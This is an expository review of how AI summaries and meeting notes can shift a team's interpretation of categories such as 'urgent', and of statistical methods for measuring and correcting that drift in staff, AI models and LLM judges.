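Suppose the complaints team has always said "no heating", and the AI summaries say "loss of service". There are four possibilities:

| | Marks the same complaints urgent | Marks different complaints urgent |
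|---|---|---|
| Team still says "no heating" | Nothing has changed | Drift, with no sign of it in the team's vocabulary |
| Team now says "loss of service" | A new name only | A new name and a changed standard |

Someone could tell the top row from the bottom row by reading a record of the team's conversations. To tell the left column from the right, they would have to give the team the same complaints to sort again.

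Agreeing on a new name could still help to change a standard by merging cases that the old names kept apart. "Loss of service" covers homes without hot water as well as homes without heating. If the team stops using separate names for them, an employee who hears that "loss of service is urgent" may start sending engineers to both.

Riedl and colleagues came closest to testing whether the words people picked up changed their thinking. Before and after using the chatbot, participants in the first experiment wrote down what strategies a customer service team should adopt. If the empathic and formal chatbots had given people different ideas about the job, the later answers should have been more alike among people who had used the same chatbot, but they were not (p = 0.442). The answers were short and varied widely, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The researchers then tried several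 other analyses of how the answers had changed, with mixed results. The interviews also asked about strategy, but the main analysis counted shared words rather than comparing the strategies.

There is some evidence that word meanings have changed in scientific writing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports a shift in the mix of senses in which writers use some words, with some words becoming more general and others more specialised. But a model may have written or edited some of those texts, so a broader use of a word in them does not show that the author would apply it more broadly when working alone.

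### When AI notes become the team's memory

Meeting notes could carry an interpretation to people who never heard the discussion. Suppose the complaints team meets to decide whether a heating failure in June is urgent. Seven people say no. The eighth says that some customers are too ill to keep warm even in summer, but doesn't press the point. The AI notes read, "Team agreed that summer heating failures are not urgent." A colleague who was on holiday reads this as the rule, and the team takes it as given at the next meeting.

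Reworked, a trade publication, quotes the head of a meeting-software company who says that a summary may record "team aligned on next steps" and leave out a person who disagreed but chose not to argue. In their opinion essay *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) point out that people treat the summary as impartial evidence when they later need to check what happened. They expect some speakers to repeat their points and choose phrases that the software is likely to record. Neither piece offers data on how often this happens.

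*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) includes a first-hand account from a collection of 1,250 interviews about AI at work. A project lead at a software company said that colleagues paid less attention in meetings because they expected AI notes, and that some did not join at all. The notes listed tasks as unassigned when someone had been given them in the meeting, and turned passing remarks into new tasks. Van Nuenen and colleagues point out that lower attendance leaves fewer people able to challenge the notes. This is one person's account of one workplace, but it shows how a record could become both less reliable and harder to correct.

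People also have to voice an objection before notes can preserve it, and it is unclear how recording affects whether they speak up. ASAE's *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026) mentions qualitative studies suggesting that recording can discourage people from speaking freely. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) describes a study in which junior staff spoke nearly as much as managers in recorded meetings, but a company that sells an AI meeting assistant took part in the study.

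*CHOIR* (2025) reports a trial of a different kind of shared memory, a chatbot that answered questions from a lab's documents and helped members update them. Four university research labs used it for a month. Students worried about how others would judge their questions and tried to keep them private, so lab directors learned less about what their students did not know. If staff are too embarrassed to ask what "urgent" means in front of the whole team, a shared record may likewise fail to show that they understand the word differently.

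Nobody appears to have published a field study that compares AI notes with what was said in a team's meetings, checks whether the notes kept minority objections, and follows how the team later applied its rules. Trials of AI meeting notes have mostly measured whether people like them. In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023), people tried AI recaps of their own meetings and valued both short highlights and full minutes. *AutoMeet* (Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado, 2025) tested automatic minutes in automotive engineering, and users agreed that the system could save a lot of effort.

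Standard tests of the software could miss a lost objection too. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) describes an evaluation in which minutes written by a person define what was worth recording. If that person left out an objection, the software is not penalized for omitting it, and including it would count as recording something unimportant.

The nearest evidence on minority views comes from public consultations. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked each person whether their view was a minority one. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. A summary of 1,000 opinions leaves out far more than the notes of an eight-person meeting, so the gap might be smaller in a team.

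Keeping every lone objection would not necessarily improve decisions. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) had groups of language models discuss a choice, then gave a final model only a shortened record of the discussion. One of their examples concerns a supplier with a clean record on electrical safety that left urgent calls for repairs unanswered for nine days. Both facts are true and relevant, and a record that keeps only one could change the decision even if it contains no errors.

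In tasks where the facts known to only one member pointed to the right answer, one model answered correctly 91% of the time when given a record of only those facts, and 6% of the time when given only the facts everyone knew. But when the researchers varied who knew what, keeping the rarest facts worked no better on average than keeping facts at random. The final model also gave more weight to a fact when it was labeled as stated by many members, and hiding those labels improved its decisions in the tasks where the lone facts were the useful ones. If people read meeting notes the same way, they could dismiss the objection about ill customers when the notes include it but add "seven agreed, one disagreed."

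## How an organisation can measure drift over time

The share of complaints that the complaints team labels urgent each month depends on both the complaints and the people who read them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest (2026), gives a formula for this. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates every day what share of the content its users see breaks its rules.

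measured share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of cases that truly belong to the category, r is the share of those cases that labellers assign to it, and f is the share of all other cases that they assign to it by mistake.

Suppose that 20% of complaints are truly urgent in the first January, and that the team marks 80% of those as urgent, along with 5% of the rest. The measured share is 0.8 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%, or 20%. A year later, the measured share is 30%. The true share may have risen to a third while the team judged as before, or it may still be 20% while the team now marks 17.5% of the other complaints as urgent. Counting more complaints would not show which explanation is right. Dobi and colleagues report that daily movements in their own figures often come less from sampling error than from unclear cases and changes in the mix of content.

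An organisation can measure drift by having people judge the same unchanged cases, called *anchor items*, at intervals. If the team marks more anchor items urgent in the second January than in the first, the increase cannot be due to more serious complaints, because the cases are the same.

Testing organisations have long checked for similar drift in marking, because an essay should get the same mark in any year. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished between markers who move away from the agreed criteria during a session and markers who apply the criteria differently in different sessions. To check for differences between years, organisations use *trend scoring*, in which current markers score some papers from an earlier year.

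Measured drift can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes essay markers who became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on a student's result was less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points long. Measurement Inc. is a testing company reporting on its own study. The markers were trained and had detailed marking schemes, so an office with a one-sentence rule should not expect the same stability.

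### Choosing and hiding the anchors

The complaints team should choose its anchors before it starts using the AI system. Once people have worked with the system, their judgements may already have changed, and the team can no longer measure the starting point. The team should save the full text of each complaint with any photographs, because a later summary might leave out what made the case difficult.

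Many of the anchors should be borderline cases. If everybody marks a gas leak urgent in both years and nobody marks a rude phone call urgent in either, those two anchors cannot show a small shift in the threshold, but a complaint about having no hot water might. Some anchors should still be clear cases. Using only borderline ones would make the work unusually difficult, and the mix of cases can itself move a category's boundary. Clear cases also help the team check whether people are still paying attention.

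Choosing anchors by their old labels can make a stable standard look as if it has drifted. Suppose a team marks 20% of complaints as urgent and its standard never changes, but its members apply it inconsistently. On a second reading, they mark as urgent 70% of the complaints they marked urgent the first time and 7.5% of the others, so the overall share stays at 20%. A manager then picks 50 complaints labelled urgent and 50 labelled not urgent, and asks the team to judge them again. The team marks as urgent 35 of the first 50 and about four of the second 50. The share marked urgent in this sample falls from 50% to 39%, which makes the team look stricter.

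Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, examined how the choice of exam papers for re-marking can by itself make unchanged markers look stricter or more lenient. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, recommend grouping the papers by their original mark, comparing each group's new marks with those a second person gave at the time, and combining the results across all groups. In their simulations, this method rarely raised a false alarm, however the papers had been chosen.

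More simply, the complaints team can use old labels to choose a good range of anchors, then ignore those labels and have everyone judge all the anchors afresh before the team starts using the AI. These new judgements become the baseline.

The anchors should look like ordinary work. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a common practice of mixing papers already scored by experts into each marker's normal pile. If each member of the complaints team handles 40 complaints a day, including three anchors a day would get through 60 in four weeks. The organisation would first have to change names and dates, and make sure that marking an anchor urgent doesn't send an engineer out for a problem that has already been fixed.

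To test for carry-over, the team has to judge the anchors without AI, which makes them stand out if every other complaint arrives with a summary and a suggested label. The supplier could hide each day's three anchors by also switching the AI off for three new, real complaints.

The order in which people see the cases can also affect their judgements. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) presents a model of marking in which a marker's severity can change over the course of a pile and depend on the quality of the previous paper. Similarly, a report of a smell of gas may make the next complaint look trivial. Shuffling the anchors separately for each person and spreading them over the day prevents these effects from always falling on the same cases.

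Staff should not learn how they did on an anchor until the study is over, because feedback can move a person's threshold, which is what the study measures.

### Adding a comparison group

A change over the year in how staff judge the same anchors may not come from the AI. A fatal gas explosion in the news, for example, could make every complaints team in the country more cautious. To allow for that, the supplier needs people who judge the same anchors but do not use the AI.

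Suppose 16 people handle complaints. In January, they all judge the same 60 anchor cases without AI. Eight of them start using the AI in February, and the other eight carry on without it. The following January, all 16 judge the same 60 cases again, still without AI.

| Anchors marked urgent | First January | Next January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Comparison group | 31% | 34% | +3 points |
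| Difference between the changes | | | +9 points |

The comparison group's 3 points reflect whatever affected everybody, such as the news or a second look at the same complaints. Subtracting them leaves an estimated AI effect of 9 points. This is the difference-in-differences method that Riedl and colleagues used. The 9 points are carry-over, because nobody had AI help with the anchors.

How certain is that figure? The eight people in the AI group made 480 judgements each January, but these are not 480 independent pieces of evidence, because a cautious person is cautious about many complaints. A safer method is to calculate one change for each person. Suppose these individual changes have a standard deviation of 8 points in each group. The standard error of the estimate is then

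√(8² ÷ 8 + 8² ÷ 8) = 4 points

With only 16 people, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.14 standard errors in each direction, from 0.4 to 17.6 points. The AI probably moved the team's standard, but the effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

The supplier could have worked this out in advance. Dobi and colleagues plan their alerts with the standard rule that a study will detect an effect at least four times in five if the effect is at least 2.8 times the standard error. Here, 2.8 standard errors is about 11 points, so a study of this size would miss a true effect of 9 points nearly half the time.

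Adding people would help more than adding anchors. Suppose each person labels 20% of the anchors differently on the two occasions through inconsistency alone. That would produce a standard deviation of √(0.2 ÷ 60), or 5.8 points, compared with the total of 8. The rest of the variation arises because the AI, or anything else that happened during the year, affects some people more than others. Extra anchors reduce only the variation from inconsistency.

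| People in each group | Anchors | 95% confidence interval around 9 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 | 0.4 to 17.6 |
| 8 | 120 | 1.6 to 16.4 |
| 16 | 60 | 3.2 to 14.8 |
| 32 | 60 | 5.0 to 13.0 |

The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the AI. Choosing the groups at random makes that more likely. Two rounds of anchors before the organisation introduces the AI would also help, because they would show whether the groups were already moving apart. If they were, they would probably have continued to do so without the AI.

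The supplier has to divide staff into an AI group and a comparison group. Dividing only the complaints would put the same staff in both groups, as in Grimon and Mills's child-welfare trial. Dividing staff within one office has a similar weakness, because the comparison group may pick up the AI group's habits in conversation, which would make the estimate too low. Using two separate offices avoids this, but a new manager in one of them could then cause the whole difference, and the interval above would not account for that.

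A company with several offices can stagger the introduction:

```
               January   April    July     October
Offices 1, 2:  no AI     AI       AI       AI
Offices 3, 4:  no AI     no AI    AI       AI
Offices 5, 6:  no AI     no AI    no AI    AI
```

Every office eventually gets the AI, and a local event in any one office has less influence on the result. In July, the company should compare offices 3 and 4 with offices 5 and 6. It should leave out offices 1 and 2, whose staff may still be drifting after three months with the system. From October, every office has the AI, so there is no comparison group. To study a change that takes years, the company would have to keep at least one office without the AI for that long.

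### Why a group can show drift that no individual can

A manager may also want to know whether a particular employee has changed. The answer depends on test–retest reliability. The *standard error of measurement* (SEM) converts reliability into the units of the scale:

SEM = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation here is the spread of scores between people. The smallest change that one person's inconsistency would rarely produce is then

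smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

The √2 accounts for error in both scores, and the 1.96 sets the limit that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. In the repeated-idea study by Zhang and colleagues, the SEM was 1.585 points, so the smallest detectable change is 1.96 × 1.414 × 1.585, or about 4.4 points out of 10.

Averaging reduces this limit because random rises and falls in different people tend to cancel out. For the average of n people, the limit is the individual limit divided by √n. With 63 researchers, it was about 0.55 points.

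The same arithmetic applies to the complaints team. The standard deviation of each person's change due to inconsistency was 5.8 points, so an individual's share of urgent anchors has to move by 1.96 × 5.8, or about 11 points, before a manager can rule out chance. The average for eight people has to move by only 4 points. If all eight people's shares rose by 9 points, the manager could be confident that the team had changed, but not that any particular person had.

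It might seem easier to check whether colleagues agree with each other. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two employees agree on 90% of the anchors in both Januaries, but the share that each marks urgent rises from 30% to 42%. The agreement expected by chance falls from 58% to 51%, so kappa rises from 0.76 to 0.79. The employees look slightly more reliable, even though both now mark many more anchors urgent. Tian and colleagues therefore also compare labels with those of policy experts. When labellers agree with each other but not with the experts, they probably share a misunderstanding.

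### Testing for a threshold shift

The 9 points do not show which form of drift took place, or whether the team simply got better at its job. Suppose the supplier knows from its records that 20 of the 60 anchors needed action within a day and 40 did not. The results might break down as follows, where c is the threshold, calculated as −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2:

| | Urgent anchors marked urgent (H) | Other anchors marked urgent (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
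|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI group, first January | 65% | 12.5% | 1.54 | 0.38 |
| AI group, next January | 80% | 23% | 1.58 | −0.05 |
| Comparison group, first January | 66% | 13.5% | 1.52 | 0.35 |
| Comparison group, next January | 70% | 16% | 1.52 | 0.24 |

Sensitivity barely changed in either group. The threshold fell by 0.43 standard deviations in the AI group and by 0.11 in the comparison group, so the AI accounts for an extra fall of 0.32. On these figures, the team has become more willing to call a complaint urgent but no better at telling urgent complaints from non-urgent ones.

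Both numbers are worth calculating even when the overall share stays the same. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, tests that compared average marks were good at detecting markers who had become stricter or more lenient, but seldom detected those who had become better or worse at telling good papers from bad ones while staying equally strict.

Sometimes staff cannot all judge the same anchors. Exam boards have this problem too, and one solution is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sets out. For a yes-or-no label it reduces to

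ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = u − s

Here p is the probability that an employee marks a complaint urgent, u is how urgent the complaint is, and s is how strict the employee is. An employee whose s is 0 has a 73% chance of marking a complaint with a u of 1 as urgent, and a 50% chance if their s rises to 1. The full model also handles ratings with several levels by subtracting a separate threshold for each step up the scale.

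If the employees' sets of anchors overlap, a computer can estimate every u and s together. A fall in an employee's s between rounds then indicates a threshold shift. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) combined this family of models with signal detection theory to study drift among exam markers.

### Testing for reweighting

To find out whether waiting time now counts for more, the supplier needs to know how the considerations differ between anchors. Somebody outside the team could score each anchor's danger (D) from 0 to 10 and record how many weeks the customer has waited (W). The analysis then fits the equation

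ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁D + b₂W + L × (c₀ + c₁D + c₂W)

where L is 0 in the first January and 1 in the next. If only c₀ differs from zero, the change is a threshold shift. If c₁ or c₂ differs from zero, the weights may have changed.

Suppose b₁ is 0.6 and b₂ is 0.2, so a week's wait counts a third as much as a point of danger. If c₁ is −0.2 and c₂ is +0.2, both weights become 0.4 and a week now counts as much as a point, which is reweighting. If c₁ is +0.6 and c₂ is +0.2, both weights double and their ratio is still three to one, so the team has become more consistent but has the same priorities. The ratio is therefore more informative than either weight alone.

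Zhang and colleagues used an equation of this kind, with 882 overall ratings, to test whether researchers had changed the weight of eight criteria. Sixty anchors can support a test of two or three considerations at most, and only if danger and waiting time vary independently. If every dangerous anchor is also recent, no analysis can show which of the two the team responded to. The set should therefore include a few dangerous new complaints and a few harmless old ones. To attribute a change in weights to the AI, the supplier would fit the equation to both groups and compare their values of c₁ and c₂.

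### Testing for redefinition

A threshold shift does not change the order of cases. If the team now marks a furious email about a late refund as urgent but not a polite letter about a faint smell of gas, a change in how dangerous a case must be to count as urgent cannot explain it. The simplest test for redefinition is to include such pairs among the anchors and look for reversals. A reversal could also result from extreme reweighting, so it is a reason to look more closely.

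Asking employees what "urgent" means can help show whether its meaning has drifted. Each employee could write a definition without looking at the handbook, then describe one complaint that only just qualifies and one that only just fails. People often repeat an official definition that they don't follow, and the two examples are harder to produce by rote. In a sorting task, employees put 30 complaints into groups that seem to belong together and name each group. The supplier can then count how many people put each pair of complaints in the same group. If employees used to group gas leaks with broken heating in a frail person's home, but now group the broken heating with threats to leave for a competitor, the categories have changed.

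Surveys allow a more formal test, called *measurement invariance*. Suppose staff rate each anchor on several scales, such as how likely the customer is to be hurt, how soon someone must act and how upset the customer is. The analysis treats each rating as

rating = intercept + loading × urgency + error

where "urgency" is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that the analysis infers from the pattern of ratings. A loading measures how closely a scale is tied to urgency.

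The analyst fits the model to both rounds and adds restrictions one at a time. The first restriction is that the same scales must have loadings in both rounds. It fails if, for example, "upset" had nothing to do with urgency before and is now central to it, which suggests redefinition. The second is that the loadings must be the same size in both rounds, and a failure suggests reweighting. The third is that the intercepts must also be equal, and a failure suggests a threshold shift on the scale concerned. Health researchers use the same sequence to look for response shift. It usually takes hundreds of respondents, so it suits a large company better than a team of eight, for which the sorting task is more realistic.

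### Tracking how people use the word

Anchors take up staff time, whereas an organisation's emails and case notes already exist. A language model can turn each sentence into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers in which passages with similar meanings get similar lists. An analyst could take every sentence in which staff wrote "urgent", average the embeddings for each quarter, and measure how far the average has moved:

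movement = 1 − cos(first average, later average)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so the movement is 0 if staff use the word in exactly the same contexts as before.

A cold winter alone would increase this number, because "urgent" would appear beside "boiler" more often. The analyst can compare "urgent" with words of similar frequency that nobody expects to change. The analyst can also shuffle the dates of the sentences to see how much change to expect by chance, much as Riedl and colleagues shuffled their lists of chatbot words. Neither check removes the effect of the weather on "urgent". The analyst must also use the same embedding model throughout, since a new version would change all the numbers.

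If staff write their notes with AI, a shift in a word's embedding may reflect the machine's style. A change in vocabulary also doesn't necessarily mean a change in standard. Embeddings are therefore most useful for deciding what to check. If "urgent" has moved closer to "cancel" and "competitor", the supplier has good reason to include angry customers and gas leaks in the next set of anchors.

### Separating people from the machine

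Having people judge anchor cases without AI measures drift in their judgement. The organisation also needs to check whether the machine has changed, because otherwise it may blame staff for drift that a new model caused.

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 answered the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5's accuracy improved.

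Vendors still change models without changing their names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months, which found that undisclosed changes were pervasive. The checks recorded the probabilities that a model gave to possible next words, which can reveal a change before it is visible in the answers.

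A customer can ask for a *pinned version*, which is a model the vendor promises to keep fixed under a given name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine vendors. All of them offered dated or numbered names, but only five documented names that customers could pin, and none gave outsiders a way to verify which model was running. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. The model behind a chatbot website is even harder to identify, because none of the seven vendors that also ran one disclosed which dated version it used.

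The complaints team should therefore save what the machine produced. Dobi and colleagues store each output with the versions of the model, the prompt and the policy. At every round, the supplier can also run the anchors through the current system and compare the results with the saved ones. It should run each anchor several times at the start, because models are inconsistent too. In Chen, Zaharia and Zou's tests, the same version gave different answers when runs were repeated 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, depending on the model.

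Saved outputs make a further comparison possible. Suppose the team judges a second set of anchors with AI help, and in the next January half of the staff, chosen at random, see the old model's saved summaries and labels while the rest see the new model's:

| Anchors marked urgent | Old model's saved output | New model's output |
|---|---|---|
| First January | 34% | (did not exist) |
| Next January | 43% | 47% |

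The share rose from 34% to 47%. People account for 9 of those 13 points, because the share rose by that much with the same complaints and the same AI output. The new model added the other 4. Without the saved outputs, the supplier would have seen only the total rise and could not have separated the two effects.

### When the judge is a machine too

Some organisations use a language model to score the work of another AI system. If the scores fall, either the work has got worse or the judge has become stricter. Such judges can differ in severity far more than trained people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve of them on essays from a Brazilian exam marked from 0 to 1,000, and their severity spanned 219 points. On another set of essays, the judges' severity spanned 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Replacing one version of a judge with another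 may therefore change the scores even if the work stays the same.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors to find out whether the monitored system or the judge that scores it has changed. The anchors are fixed answers that people scored before monitoring began, and the current judge scores one of them after every few new answers. The anchors stay the same even if the monitored system gets worse, so only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores for them and the human scores.

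Two alarms run at the same time, a main alarm for the new answers and another for the anchors. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of answers after the main alarm, Li's rule attributes the drift to the judge. If only the main alarm goes off within that number of answers, the rule attributes the drift to the system.

Each alarm in the anchor test works like a series of bets. The series starts with one unit of imaginary money, with a bet on each new score that the judge's gap from the human scores has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 in 100, however often anyone checks. Li ran ten such series, for five qualities in two directions, which kept the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. A common alternative, running an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised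 a false alarm in 75% of Li's simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

With 200 anchors and one scored for every five new answers, the method detected a real change of judge version in all 60 runs. It never attributed the change to the monitored system, though partly because the new version was more lenient and the main alarm responds only to falling scores. In a harder test that gave the judge stricter instructions, Li's rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in every run on another. The method can fail with too few anchors. In a simulated change with 50 anchors and one scored for every twenty new answers, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the main alarm went off long before the anchors had supplied enough evidence.

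The warning about repeated tests also applies to people. A manager who checks the anchor results every Friday and acts on the first significant change will eventually act on noise. The supplier should fix the dates of its tests in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

Li's method relies on the human scores for the anchors staying valid, but interpretation drift changes human standards. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a person and an automated judge label each sampled conversation separately, and a second reviewer settles any disagreement. When agreement falls too far, the organisation investigates the people and the judge together, since either could be the cause.

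### Remembered anchors, new staff and outdated cases

People may recognise an anchor and repeat their old answer, which would hide drift. Zhang and colleagues did not tell their researchers that they would see an idea again, but still could not rule out an effect of familiarity. A memorable complaint, such as one about a parrot that imitates the smoke alarm, is therefore a poor anchor.

The supplier can measure the effect of memory by choosing 120 anchors and keeping a random half in reserve. In the second January, staff judge both the 60 they have seen before and the 60 they have not. If they mark 36% of the old ones urgent and 42% of the new ones, memory is probably lowering the first figure. The reserve set can check the repeated anchors but cannot replace them, because it has no earlier judgements from the same people to compare with.

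New staff can make figures appear to drift or hide real drift. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI system that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked throughout, and a second joined in May. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. Between May and August, the system's adjusted score rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the second reviewer's stricter scoring offset 0.34 of that rise, so the raw average hardly moved.

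Zhang and Esposito could make the adjustment only because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches. A single correction for strictness would not have worked because the gap between the reviewers varied by the type of problem. The newcomer was far harsher about delays in the conversation, which call for a judgement of degree, but the two almost agreed about whether the video had frozen. The newcomer also reported critical failures less often, despite being stricter overall.

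The complaints team should likewise have newcomers judge the anchors in their first week, before they learn the team's habits. It can then report one figure for the people who were present throughout, which isolates change within individuals, and another for the whole team, which reflects what customers experience.

Overlap between reviewers cannot reveal a change they all share. If both of Zhang and Esposito's reviewers had become more lenient over the summer, the interview system would have seemed to improve. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this and assume it did not happen. They could have tested this assumption by having the reviewers rescore some of the March recordings in August.

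Anchors also go out of date. A complaint about a type of meter that the supplier no longer installs will look odd, and staff may judge it carelessly or guess its purpose. Replacing the whole set at once would break the comparison with earlier years, so it is better to replace a few anchors at a time and have staff judge the old and new ones in the same round, so that the supplier can compare them.

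When Pinterest officially changes a labelling policy, its experts relabel the existing set under the new version. Tian and colleagues count how many items changed label to measure how much the policy itself changed, and they judge labellers only against the new labels. A supplier that skipped the relabelling could mistake correct use of the new policy for drift.

Finally, people who know that they are being tested may take more care than usual. Staff should know that anchors exist, since secret tests could damage their trust in the supplier, but they need not know which cases are anchors. Using the results in appraisals would give staff a reason to identify them. The supplier can check whether this has happened by comparing the time staff spend on anchors with the time they spend on new complaints that they also judge without AI. If people spend four minutes on an anchor and two on a new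 complaint of similar length, they have probably learned to spot the anchors, and the results reflect how they judge when they think they are being tested.

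## What can prevent or correct drift

An organisation that finds its staff using "urgent" differently first has to decide whether it wants the old meaning back. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues worry about drift that nobody notices or manages, but they stress that drift is not inherently harmful, because repeated work with AI can also help people learn.

Suppose the anchor items show two changes in the complaints team. The team now puts a three-week-old complaint about a missed appointment ahead of a new one about a sparking fuse box. Nobody chose this change, and the AI summaries begin with the waiting time but the rule is about harm, so the supplier should reverse it. The team also now marks a complaint urgent if the customer has insulin in the fridge and a prepayment meter that is about to run out. The handbook doesn't mention prepayment meters, but spoiled insulin could harm the customer within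 a day, so the new usage serves the rule better than the old one. The supplier should add it to the handbook with a date and review recent complaints that the team turned down.

The team should not make this decision alone, since its members may all have drifted together. Tian and colleagues report that at Pinterest, the experts who write a policy are also its "ultimate interpreters". Specialists label the reference cases, and experienced reviewers oversee everyone else. Dobi and colleagues report that when an item keeps causing trouble, specialists work out why. They have the policy clarified if it is ambiguous, or correct the labeller if the labeller was wrong.

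For the gas and electricity supplier, the decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the handbook, perhaps a head of customer safety. A public agency may have less freedom. If a statute requires child-protection staff to judge present danger, managers cannot redefine "high risk" to mean a long family record.

The rules for overruling a machine also affect whether anyone hears about a problem. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. An official who changes its estimate needs a second person to validate the change. Officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Staff have a reason to agree with the tool if only disagreement needs validation, so a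 supplier that wants to learn about drift should review a sample of both agreements and disagreements.

### What researchers have tested

Most evidence on remedies concerns single decisions, and none of the studies below tested a remedy in an office that had used AI for months.

| Measure | Mainly addresses | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Threshold shift, reweighting | Mostly single decisions |
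| Warning that the AI makes mistakes | Threshold shift | Carry-over, minutes after the AI was off |
| Showing the source beside the summary | Redefinition | Single decisions |
| Versioned definitions with examples | All three forms | Short writing sessions |
| Fixed test sets | Model change, errors in the figures | Over a year of use at one company, with no comparison group |
| Joint rating sessions | Threshold shift, redefinition | Repeated ratings without AI |
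| Prompts to reflect | All three forms | Single decisions, for similar prompts |

Balanced feedback, which moved labellers' thresholds on the DiagnosUs app, is a further option where the right answers are known.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Employees can record their own answer before seeing the machine's, so they have to think about the case instead of just approving a suggestion. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that deliberately interrupts quick acceptance.

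Agudo and colleagues tested the effect of judging a case before seeing an AI's answer. In their study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged how likely each of three defendants was to be guilty. A supposed AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. One group judged each case before confirming or changing the AI's answer, and the other group judged it afterward.

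For the last defendant, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong answer judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the AI's answer. In the end, 43% of them gave a correct final answer, compared with 34% of those who had started with the AI, and chance could explain that difference. In a second experiment with 260 people, about 30% of each group answered correctly with the AI present in all three cases where it was wrong.

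In the first experiment, only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first adopted the wrong answer outright, while 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, which counted as incorrect. The machine seems to have left them unsure more often than it persuaded them.

Expertise does not stop people from shifting their judgements towards an AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an independent estimate, saw the AI's, and then revised their own about halfway towards it. An expert who began at 20% and saw 40% would typically end near 30%. The experts shifted whether the AI's estimate was better or worse than their own, and they shifted more under time pressure.

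Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with better results, on food choices and on pretrial risk, in which people who answered first were more accurate than those who saw the AI's output first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier research that, in one-off decisions, forcing functions reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do. It also cites a study in which three such measures did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

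All of this concerns the case being judged. The faces task is more informative about drift, and in that task people's own answers moved towards the network's even when they judged first. An employee who sees the machine's label right after giving her own can learn from it just as well as one who sees it before.

The measure still leaves a useful record. If the complaints team writes down its first answers, the supplier can see whether they are changing without waiting for the next round of anchor items. Reducing the learning itself would probably require hiding the machine's answer entirely in some cases. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, using the AI only as a second opinion, and having a third party settle any disagreement between the two. If each of eight employees handles 40 complaints a day and disagrees with the AI on 15% of them, the third party must settle 48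 complaints a day.

People may also dislike the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

### Labels and warnings

Telling people that a suggestion comes from AI is easy, but it had almost no effect in the annotation experiment. Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators who saw this label rated the suggestions about as helpful as other annotators did and kept accepting them.

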